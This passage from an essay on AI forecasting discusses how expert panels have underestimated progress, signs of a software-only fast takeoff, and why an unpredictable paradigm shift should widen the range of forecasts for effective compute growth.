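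This panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A year later, Claude helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Together these results suggest that the panel's dates are too late, although an early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

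Another group made more accurate forecasts over one year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. Neither group's record shows that anyone can predict a paradigm shift, because most of the progress they were forecasting came from improving and scaling existing methods.

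### Signs to watch for

The January 2026 LessWrong post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists observations that would make its author expect AI progress to accelerate through software alone. Most concern the returns to research and the need for compute, but several are also relevant to a paradigm shift.

| Sign | Strength, according to the post | Position in December 2026 |
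|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Strong | Untested, because compute is still growing |
| Groups with little compute keep making large contributions | Strong | Some support, such as Moonshot's hybrid models |
| Findings from small experiments carry over to large models | Strong | Mixed: hybrids kept their gain at 7 billion weights, but Lion's advantage vanished in independent tests |
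| Major architectural breakthroughs keep arriving at the old pace | Relatively weak | No new architecture has matched the transformer's gain |
| Neuroscience shows that much more efficient learning algorithms exist | Relatively weak | No theory has led to a working method at scale |

The author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Takeoff could be "bumpy", with AI-driven research accelerating at first and then running into diminishing returns before reaching superintelligence. A new paradigm could restart the acceleration, so a slowdown would not show that takeoff was over.

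Another sign is a new method that improves faster than the established one before it can compete with it. Grace points out that people could have predicted the jump in the speed of weapons crossing the Atlantic, because rockets were improving faster than planes before they could travel that far. Researchers can look for the same pattern by comparing new methods with the transformer at several small scales. Suppose a method needs four times as much compute as the transformer at 10^20 FLOP. A single test at that scale would make it look useless, but if its relative efficiency grows with compute as C^0.28, as the transformer's did against the LSTM, it would draw level at about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and be 12 times as efficient at 10^26.

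A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that signs from today's research could all be uninformative, because superintelligence may depend on some ability that AI can scale up but people cannot, such as inventing new concepts or learning from very few experiments. Measuring human research would then be like predicting how fast COVID-19 would spread from the number of years before it existed. The post's author replied that early AI researchers will probably resemble a larger human workforce, so today's returns to research still matter at the beginning. That is a good reason to track those returns, but tracking them would not help anyone foresee a method that gave AI a new ability.

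### Why an unpredictable shift widens the forecast

Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts close to impossible to forecast. They also warn that small uncertainties about growth quickly become enormous. If effective compute might grow 5× to 20× a year, the high estimate after five years is about 1,000 times the low one. They conclude that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

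Leaving an unpredictable event out of a model amounts to giving it a probability of zero. A paradigm shift could speed up or slow down AI progress. If current methods reach their limits, which Genewein and colleagues think could happen by the end of the decade, progress may stall until someone finds a successor. If a successor arrives while current methods still work, AI capabilities could jump.

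Suppose a forecast puts growth in effective compute over five years at 5 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of more than 7 is then about 2%, as is the chance of less than 3. If there is also a 20% chance that a stall removes 3 orders of magnitude and a 20% chance that a new method adds 3 instead, the median stays at 5, but the chance of each extreme rises to about 18%. The 20% figures are illustrative. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities of very fast progress do not include this extra spread, because their model has no paradigm shifts.

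Alexander would widen the range much less, because he expects companies to get past any stall quickly with an existing idea. Extrapolating the current trend would then be a good forecast even if AI needs a new paradigm, but only if one of the existing ideas works and the new method improves no faster than the old one. In superconductors, the new materials improved faster than the old ones. Physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and the new ceramics passed 90 within about a year of their discovery.
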